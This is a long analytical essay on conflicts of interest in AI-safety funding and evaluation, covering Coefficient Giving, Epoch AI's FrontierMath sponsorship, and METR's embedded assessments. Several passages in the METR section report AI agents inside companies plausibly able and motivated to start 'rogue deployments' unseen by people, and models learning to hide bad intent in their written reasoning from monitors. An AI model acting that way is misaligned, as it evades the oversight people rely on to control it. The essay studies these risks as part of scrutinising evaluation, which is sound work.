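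An employee with a conflict of interest can step aside while colleagues decide on a grant, but recusal can't resolve a donor's conflict in the same way, because the staff who decide still know whose money it is and what he has invested in. They may try to please him without being told to, and may guess wrong about what he wants. Moskovitz's public call for a slowdown probably helps, because Coefficient's staff can infer from it that he won't punish them for funding Anthropic's critics.

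The transfer to a nonprofit removed one motive, since the couple can't spend the proceeds on themselves. They gave up much more money than Kokotajlo or Coxon did, but a smaller share of their wealth. Donors still care about how much they can give away, though. Someone who has promised to fight malaria and prevent extinction may want a higher share price as much as someone who would spend the money on themselves, and may feel more comfortable wanting it.

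Selling the shares would end the conflict, and a fixed schedule for selling them would reduce it. If the nonprofit had to sell a tenth of its original holding every quarter, it would have less at stake after each sale and couldn't delay in the hope of a better price. An outside committee, with a budget that Good Ventures couldn't withdraw, could decide on grants that directly concern Anthropic. Naming the nonprofit would let people check a claim that now depends on a spokesman's word and an angry thread.

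### Forty billion dollars a year

Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff could soon be much larger than anything Moskovitz and Tuna have given. The seven founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. Each $1 change in the share price now changes the pledge's value by about $1.35 billion.

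Anthropic is also setting up a charitable fund. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and lets the board add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At the offer price, 5 percent was worth about $75 billion. If that price were the baseline and the board added the shares, a 50 percent rise would more than double the fund's value, to about $158 billion. Anyone hoping for money from the fund has a strong reason to want Anthropic to grow. The company will own the fund outright but says it won't use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

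Berger's figure of roughly $40 billion a year comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable wealth. If the owners spend a tenth of it each year, that would be $37 billion a year, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger added that this would still be less than 10 percent of American giving.

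Much of this money may come late or not at all. OpenAI has postponed its share sale. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Several senior people at Anthropic have signed a pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, but the pledge isn't legally binding. Rich people also often take years to start giving on a large scale.

Coefficient has already begun to spend more in anticipation. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Berger has said that Coefficient may grow a lot but that he doesn't expect it to dominate, and he told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Most of its money so far has come from Facebook, but Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and reports that people expect it to be one of the two main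 channels for the new giving. It therefore has to stay on good terms with the people whose company its grantees examine, even if Good Ventures sells all its Anthropic shares.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The description fits future funding better than present funding. If it comes true, safety groups will have the most money during a boom and will have to cut staff after a crash, when companies short of cash may be tempted to skip safety tests.

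### Who will accept the money

Anthropic's new safety policy recommends that AI companies pay for outside reviews by organisations with no financial interest in the companies. Karnofsky himself has noted that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI-safety researchers and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

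Transformer compared how possible recipients deal with this, as of March 2026.

| Organisation | Policy on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR, which evaluates AI models | Refuses companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer | Refuses companies that develop frontier AI, and currently their employees too |
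| Epoch AI, which tracks AI's capabilities | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | No published policy on gifts from employees |

The right policy depends on what an organisation does. An evaluator that must sometimes tell a company its model is unsafe needs the strictest policy. A charity that campaigns against Anthropic can probably accept a donation from an Anthropic engineer without much harm, since someone who funds campaigns against their own employer isn't buying it favourable treatment.

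All these policies leave a gap for Anthropic money that arrives through other funders, and that gap matters more than the differences between the policies. Tarbell turns away a $100 gift from an Anthropic engineer, but the main funder of its publication is Coefficient, whose main donors moved Anthropic shares now worth billions into a nonprofit. A strict recipient will also have to decide whether to accept grants from Coefficient's shared funds when Anthropic employees have given to them, since the grants no longer identify the individual donors. Donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts that Anthropic offers its staff through companies such as Daffy, can create the same problem.

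A rule based on the original source of the money would close the gap, but might leave some groups with almost no funding. The obvious alternatives are government grants and older foundations with no AI shares. A cap would be easier to meet. For example, an evaluator could take no more than a fifth of its budget from people or foundations with a large stake in any one AI company, and publish that percentage each year.

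### How to read a field with one main funder

Coefficient differs from the other cases because it gives money away and publishes few dated predictions that can be scored. Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of its money. It doesn't sell forecasts, but their wealth and its chances of attracting new donors both grow when people have more confidence in AI, particularly in Anthropic. The couple have given up a personal profit worth billions, and Moskovitz has said things that could lower the value of the Anthropic shares. Outside checks are weak because grantees can't dismiss a funder and most of them hope to apply again.

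Coefficient Giving's record is mixed. Berger told Smith that its early bets on AI safety "have aged really well", and it took the subject seriously years before most foundations. That is stronger evidence of foresight about AI than of the grants making anyone safer. One of the largest early bets was the $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Moskovitz later fell out with that company's leaders as it became more of a business.

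Readers don't have to discount everything a Coefficient grantee publishes, but agreement among ten grantees is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent sources. Agreement that Anthropic is safer than its rivals deserves the most suspicion, since it fits both the donors' investment and the grantmakers' friendships. Those ties don't explain a grantee's claim that Anthropic should stop.

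## Epoch AI: research paid for by donors and by AI companies

In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures how fast AI is advancing. Epoch also does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies whose models it tests. It doesn't campaign for or against AI, and people on every side of the AI debate use its numbers. A bias in those numbers could therefore affect forecasts by people who have never taken money from an AI company.

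### What Epoch publishes and who relies on it

Epoch keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. Its researchers use satellite images and building permits to work out how much computing power a new site will have and when it will open. They also test models on benchmarks (standard sets of problems) and combine scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters need such figures because AI companies keep much of this information to themselves.

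The annual review by Epoch AI (2026) includes comments from some of these users. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the index to estimate how fast AI software had been improving, and put the result into the project's model. Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran MIRI and now manages Coefficient's work on AI governance, said Epoch's reports often supply numbers for Coefficient's estimates of when powerful AI will arrive. Those estimates affect its grants.

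The AI Futures Project and Coefficient use Epoch's work, so if all three expect rapid progress, a reader has fewer than three independent opinions. But having such users also gives Epoch a good reason to be accurate, since a funder that plans its grants around a wrong number will waste money.

### Ninety-six percent from one funder

Epoch AI lists its donations of $70,000 or more on its website. Those with a stated amount have totalled about $50.1 million since June 2022, and Coefficient gave $47.8 million of that, or 96 percent. Without the October grant, its share would still be 92 percent. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support other organisations described above, together gave about $1.2 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 in January 2025 for a trial of a new benchmark, some months after starting his hedge fund.

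Epoch also names its clients but doesn't disclose what they pay. OpenAI commissioned a mathematics benchmark, Google DeepMind commissioned reports and tests, and xAI paid for an evaluation of its models. Anthropic paid for a small pilot in 2024. The investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital, the British government and the EU's AI Office are also clients.

In 2025 Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and clients and spent $5 million. Coefficient's listed grants for that year would be 83 percent of the money raised. The listed donations total almost $10 million, which would leave only about $350,000 for client fees and other income, unless Epoch spread some grants over several years in its accounts. Losing Coefficient could close most of the organisation, while losing OpenAI as a client would be a minor problem.

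Epoch's rankings don't consistently favour Anthropic, which is the obvious bias to look for because Coefficient's main donors have the ties to Anthropic described in the previous section. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a 2026 result that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index. It also lists an article from May saying that Claude models were worse at mathematics than their general ability would suggest.

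### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

Epoch announced a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. Its problems were new and unpublished, and many would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The best models solved less than 2 percent. The secrecy was supposed to stop AI companies from training their models on the answers, and Epoch told the mathematicians who wrote the problems not to discuss them by email.

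OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced a new model, o3, on 20 December.

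OpenAI said o3 had solved more than 25 percent of the problems. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not yet say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers.

In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many contributors hadn't known who was paying, and The Decoder reported that most had believed only Epoch would use their work. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of the mathematicians had told her they would have reconsidered taking part. Some contributors had meant to help the public measure AI and feared they had helped a company make it more powerful.

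Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch later clarified that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch had told only some of them. The public didn't learn the sponsor's name because of OpenAI's secrecy clause, but Epoch alone was responsible for leaving so many contributors uninformed.

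Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch had a held-out set that OpenAI hadn't seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that his team was still developing that set. He thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it.

### Did OpenAI inflate o3's score?

Epoch has admitted the late disclosure. Critics also suspected that OpenAI had used its access to raise o3's score. OpenAI denied this, and nobody has shown that it happened. OpenAI could have raised the score by training the model on the answers, or by repeatedly testing versions of it on the problems and keeping whatever worked best. The second method wouldn't have broken a promise not to train on the problems.

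The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the held-out set was a sham, because OpenAI would receive the problems without solutions and could pay other mathematicians to solve them. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently.

That prediction was wrong. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch published its own test on 18 April 2025. The version of o3 that OpenAI had just released to the public solved about 10 percent of the problems, below the 25 percent announced in December.

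The lower score does not prove that the December figure was false. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI had tested a version with more computing power, and had also published a lower score in December. ARC Prize, which runs a different benchmark, also distinguishes the December model, "o3-preview", from the one released to the public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have given the model better tools, and may have tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

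A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported a score of 32 percent and Epoch measured 11 percent, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. If o3-mini had memorised the answers, it should have done well in Epoch's test too, because many of the problems were probably the same. Different testing conditions are therefore a more likely explanation than memorised answers, though OpenAI could still have used the problems to improve the tools and settings for its own test.

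Nobody appears to have tested the December version of o3 on FrontierMath independently, so its score remains unconfirmed.

### What the held-out problems show

Epoch can look for an unfair advantage by comparing OpenAI's models' results on problems whose answers OpenAI has with their results on problems whose answers it lacks. It reported such comparisons in the newsletters *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tiers 1–3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a harder set that Epoch added in 2025 and OpenAI also paid for.

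| Model | Problems | Solved when OpenAI has the answers | Solved when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs) | Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

The Tier 4 results are reassuring. OpenAI doesn't even have the questions for the 20 held-out problems, so Romer's objection doesn't apply to them. All three models did better on those problems than on the 28 that OpenAI can see, though the held-out problems may be easier.

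On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has every question but lacks the solutions to 53 of the 290. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, a difference that Epoch found was not statistically significant. With so few held-out problems, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. The comparison is good evidence against a huge advantage from having the solutions, but it could easily miss a modest one. It also concerns models released long after o3.

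FrontierMath also contained far more errors than Epoch had estimated. Epoch originally estimated that 7 percent of the problems contained errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). An audit then found errors in 42 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the new version, released in June 2026, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

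Scores rose for every developer's models, while the rankings stayed much the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4, although OpenAI was the only company with access to the problems. Mistakes in the benchmark probably distorted its scores more than OpenAI's sponsorship did. Epoch lists OpenAI as the client for a 2026 FrontierMath data audit. This is presumably the audit that found the mistakes, so OpenAI may have helped to pay for that work too.

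Epoch's newer benchmarks avoid the problem of secret answers by using questions that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of open research problems whose solutions a computer can check. In another, announced in September 2026, AI systems try to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A sponsor therefore has no solutions to leak, but it could still gain from seeing the questions before its rivals.

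### Rules adopted since 2025

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath had "diminished confidence" in its models' results on the benchmark. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and name the funders before releasing anything. These promises address the problem much better than an apology could, because they remove the sponsor's advantage as well as disclosing it.

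Epoch's public lists of donors and clients let readers see most conflicts of interest. The lists would be more useful if they included clients' fees, since a reader can't tell whether OpenAI has paid $100,000 or several million. One commenter on the contractor's post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch may also leave engagements worth less than $30,000 off the lists.

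This disclosure has been preserved fairly well when other people reuse the data, though disclosures can get lost that way. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) republishes Epoch's results and states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch says it prefers projects that give it full editorial control over anything it publishes. Its evaluation of Grok 4 is a good example. xAI paid for the test and provided free computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published a score of 2 percent on Tier 4, a result few companies would choose to pay for. In fairness to xAI, Epoch also disclosed that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

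Editorial control does less to protect Epoch from the temptation to please clients in order to win more work. Epoch's policy is to charge at least as much as commercial consultants, so that donors' money doesn't subsidise AI companies. This is sensible, but it means Epoch can profit from a client and could lose future work by annoying them. So far OpenAI has kept hiring Epoch after a test that embarrassed OpenAI, which suggests that the pressure is bearable.

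Epoch also refuses to lobby or recommend policies. This may matter more than the rules about money, because in experiments by Moore and colleagues, taking a side was enough to bias people. Epoch's staff can still express strong opinions. One co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start an AI-safety organisation, while Besiroglu and three colleagues left to found Mechanize, a company that helps automate jobs. Staff who disagree this much can catch one another's mistakes, although most of them probably share the view that AI is very important.

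### Owning AI shares

Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio. It says any gains will give it more to spend "in scenarios when our work matters most". Rapid AI progress would make reliable data more urgent and researchers more expensive to hire. A safety funder can defend its AI shares as the same kind of hedge.

The objection is that Epoch helps shape the beliefs that move the price of such shares, and that some of its clients are professional investors. Epoch exists to tell the public how fast AI is advancing, so it is awkward for it to own shares that gain value when the public believes progress is very fast.

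How much this matters depends on the size of the investment, which Epoch's funding page doesn't give. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* shows total assets of $95,779 at the end of 2024, but that was before Epoch left the charity that had been handling its money. If Epoch now kept $20 million in reserve, with a quarter of it in AI shares, and those shares doubled in value, it would gain $5 million, as much as it spent in 2025.

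Epoch is too small to move Nvidia's share price much, so it has little reason to slant a report for profit. Motivated reasoning is the more likely danger, since good news about AI would also be good for Epoch's reserves.

The hedge also looks weak because Epoch gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient, which may have less to give after a crash, just as the shares Epoch holds lose value. Epoch therefore has a better case for owning government bonds. If it keeps the shares, it could at least publish their value each year and ban trades shortly before it releases research that might affect their price.

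### How far to trust Epoch's numbers

Donors pay for most of Epoch's work, and companies, governments and investors pay for the rest. More of this income depends on accuracy than in most of the earlier cases, because clients and forecasters use the figures and may notice when they are wrong. Most of the financial pressure is still in the same direction, towards presenting AI as capable and important. AI companies like high scores, the shares gain from optimism, and few people would fund an organisation to track a technology they thought unimportant.

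Epoch has given up little money for its views, but it has published low scores for paying clients and publicly corrected its best-known product. Outsiders can check many of its estimates against company accounts, satellite images or their own tests, but they can't check a secret benchmark this way, which is why OpenAI's hidden role did so much damage. Epoch's board offers limited reassurance about its main funder, Open Philanthropy, because two of the four directors, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, worked there when Epoch began.

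Epoch's forecasting record is short but encouraging. In a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, it projected that a model would reach 70 percent on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. A company selling AI would have welcomed that projection, so readers had some reason to discount it. Claude Fable 5 passed 70 percent in June 2026, though on the corrected problems, which produced higher scores. Epoch's funding is little reason to discount its databases and somewhat more reason to discount its longer-range projections. A score that an AI company reports for itself is best treated as unconfirmed until there is an independent test.

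## METR: an evaluator that takes no money from the companies it assesses

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI companies' models. It refuses payment from those companies, unlike Epoch, which accepts money from companies whose models it tests. METR studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, to find out whether the companies that build them are likely to lose control of them. The group began inside the Alignment Research Center, a safety charity, and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

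### Why forecasters rely on METR

METR is best known for its work on time horizons, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. The AI Futures Project used time horizons in its forecasts. *Landmark new METR report*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, calls METR's graph "the single most watched measure of AI progress".

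A small error in the doubling time can move a forecast by years. An agent's time horizon must double about 7.4 times to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. That takes 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only 30 months at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026.

A graph showing rapid AI progress benefits both the companies that sell AI agents and the charities that warn about them. Refusing company money therefore removes only one of METR's reasons to exaggerate.

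### METR's rules and funders

METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that donations pay for its work. It also refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, which is stricter than the policy Transformer reported in March. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its report on the company concerned.

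METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard and Sijbrandij foundations, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Britain's AI Security Institute has contributed, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is far more than Epoch's yearly budget, although the commitments may cover several years.

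METR has many supporters, so it looks much less dependent on one donor than Epoch does. But its public list of supporters gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether a few donors supply most of the money. METR (2026) also says its confidentiality rules cover some information about funding and relationships with AI companies.

Some of METR's supporters have ties to AI investments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to METR, has distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. Jane Street, another supporter, invested in Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which owned a large stake in Anthropic. A ban on gifts from AI companies' employees still allows gifts from people who profit when those companies grow.

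### Apollo Research asks to be paid

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, takes nearly the opposite approach to METR. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Epoch, runs it. Apollo says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as they would in larger and older industries. It won't accept payment that depends on the result, or grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

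The ban on payment by results removes the crudest incentive, but the prospect of repeat business can still influence an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million for an assessment, and a satisfied client has an 80 percent chance of ordering four more. If a harsh report cuts that chance to 40 percent, the evaluator loses an expected $1.6 million in future fees, which is more than it charged for the original assessment.

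The AI companies METR assesses don't pay it, but they can still deny it access. Donors fund METR partly because it can look inside these companies, so losing access could make it less attractive to them, although it might also anger them into giving more.

Charging companies for evaluations, as Apollo does, has some advantages. The evaluator doesn't have to persuade frightened donors that the danger is growing, and charities don't end up paying to test the products of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. METR's approach is still safer when an evaluator may have to tell a company that its AI model is dangerous, because the company has no payments to withhold.

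### Gyges's objections

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), in the newsletter Very Sane AI, answers no to the question in its title.

Gyges is most troubled by friendships between METR's staff and people at AI companies. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing it. METR's disclosure confirms the ties but gives little information about how many of the people assessing a particular company have them. Publishing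 that number with each assessment would help. Apollo's published recusal rule wouldn't solve the problem, because it covers only financial interests.

Gyges also points out that METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Gyges thinks METR could sell them for many millions of dollars, but is sure it never would. METR agrees that the free tokens are "significant" and says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. The tokens METR uses to test the donor's own model are a form of access, since testing a model requires running it, but those it uses for other research save it money, much as a cash grant would. METR could pay for the latter itself or publish what they are worth.

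Some of METR's money may also come indirectly from people with a stake in Anthropic. Gyges says METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient Giving funded the programme. Neither organisation appears on METR's list of supporters, though the list ends with "many others". Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh of the total, far less than Coefficient's share of Epoch's donations.

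Staff as well as money move between these organisations. Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees once held senior roles at Coefficient. Ajeya Cotra, the Epoch director who came from Open Philanthropy, is now a researcher at METR.

Gyges is less persuasive about METR's size. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges doubted that even a handful of them worked on evaluations. A month later, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Still, Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each evaluator.

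The last objection, that Anthropic can dismiss METR, is probably the most important because better disclosure or more donors wouldn't fix it, though Gyges treats it as the least important. METR doesn't appear to have replied to the essay, but it had said earlier that its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits. It was Amodei who made the comparison with bank supervisors.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

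Anthropic announced the new arrangement on 15 October. It gave the six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information but can't veto its reports, as Boero also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

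Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should neither own shares in a company they assess nor depend on it financially or operationally. METR's free tokens are in tension with the second condition.

Anthropic used to have more formal control over METR's reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions while it reviewed the text.

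Deeper access came with many more redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

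That list shows readers how much is missing, but they still can't check it. The AI Futures Project's November forecast relied on this report, so the change in its date depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

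The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* support that judgement. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gets six weeks of access to a handful of models, which it says is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. It approves each person Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information.

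Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because those may be the company's most capable models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to it. Transluce will also tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule prevents misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what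 its employees can reveal.

METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks like contract work, and cites a report that the company turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has a far larger conflict of interest than one that takes a fee.

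### Auditors and bank examiners

| | Who pays | Who chooses | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a US listed company | The company | Directors on its audit committee | The company, which must disclose the change |
| US bank examiner | A government agency, sometimes from fees on banks | The agency | The agency |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic and METR | Either side |
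| Apollo under its usual terms | The company | The company and Apollo | Either side |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with free computing from OpenAI | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI controls the access |

METR is financially more independent than an ordinary auditor, which is paid by the company it audits. But the law requires a listed company to have an auditor and, if it dismisses one, to tell investors whether they had disagreed about the accounts. No comparable law prevents Anthropic from ending its work with METR. It would mainly be deterred by embarrassment, since it has publicly promised outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

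Evaluators can be funded by the companies they assess and still be independent, as bank examiners are. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its budget from fees on those banks. The banks can't withhold the fees because they dislike an examiner, and they can't choose a friendlier one. AI companies could likewise pay into a fund that a public body would use to appoint evaluators, whom only that body could remove. Evaluators would then get the fair pay Apollo wants without having to please a client.

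Even that wouldn't make the evaluators auditors in the full sense. Financial auditors check a company's books against detailed rules that their profession has developed over many decades. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the METR researcher Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, warned that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. If she is right, readers need to see the evidence as well as the evaluator's verdict, which makes Anthropic's redactions a bigger problem.

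### Results that somebody didn't want

METR's best-known unexpected result came from a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR allowed them to use AI for some tasks but not others. METR (2025) reported that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers thought it was making them faster.

The trial's result was bad news for companies that sell coding tools, and it gave donors less reason to fear that AI would soon automate AI research. METR published it anyway, which is good evidence that it reports inconvenient results, though surprising findings also attract attention. METR warned that the trial covered only early-2025 tools in one setting, so it is weak evidence of what programmers can do with AI now.

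A later finding shows METR's independence from the companies more than from its donors. In February and March 2026, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. This was unwelcome to the companies but probably not to METR's donors, since METR exists because people fear losing control of AI.

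In its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage (harmful actions a model might take on its own), METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, which people can monitor for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide those signs.

Anthropic first replied that it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed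 some of the problems in the draft.

METR's questions changed what the company told the public, which is better evidence of METR's usefulness than its agreement that the risk was low. The review also shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

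A year later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But it disagreed about whether those models had passed a warning level Anthropic had set for AI speeding up research, and thought they might already have done so. That view would be unwelcome to a company that expects to judge for itself whether it has passed its own warning levels, especially just before selling shares to the public.

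METR has also published bad news about itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public AI models and later probed its computer systems. METR believed the attackers hadn't reached anything sensitive. Companies share secrets with METR only if they trust its security, so it had a good reason to keep quiet.

### How much METR's approval is worth

METR's donors pay for measurements that companies, governments and forecasters use, and these users may notice large errors. But donors mostly give before they know whether METR's warnings were right. Like Epoch, METR is mainly under pressure to present AI as powerful and important. When it assesses a particular company, friendships and the need for access encourage it to be reassuring instead.

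METR has given up fees that Apollo would accept. Its staff sacrifice less than Gyges implies by mentioning "non-profit salaries", since METR's *Careers* page advertises base pay "competitive with top AI labs". They don't receive Anthropic shares, as Anthropic's employees do, but they could hope to work there later, as many AI-safety researchers have done. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a wait before someone takes a job with the other party.

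An evaluator's reassurance is much weaker evidence if the evaluator fears losing access to models. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model poses a serious risk. A strict evaluator would give a low risk rating to 95 percent of low-risk models and 20 percent of seriously risky ones, so a low rating should reduce the reader's estimate to 5 percent. If fear of losing access led the evaluator to give 60 percent of seriously risky models a low rating, that rating should reduce the estimate only to about 14 percent.

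Nobody knows which of these hypothetical evaluators METR resembles more. It has published criticism of Anthropic several times and kept its access, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates disagreement about details. METR has not yet had to tell the company publicly that a model was too dangerous to keep using.
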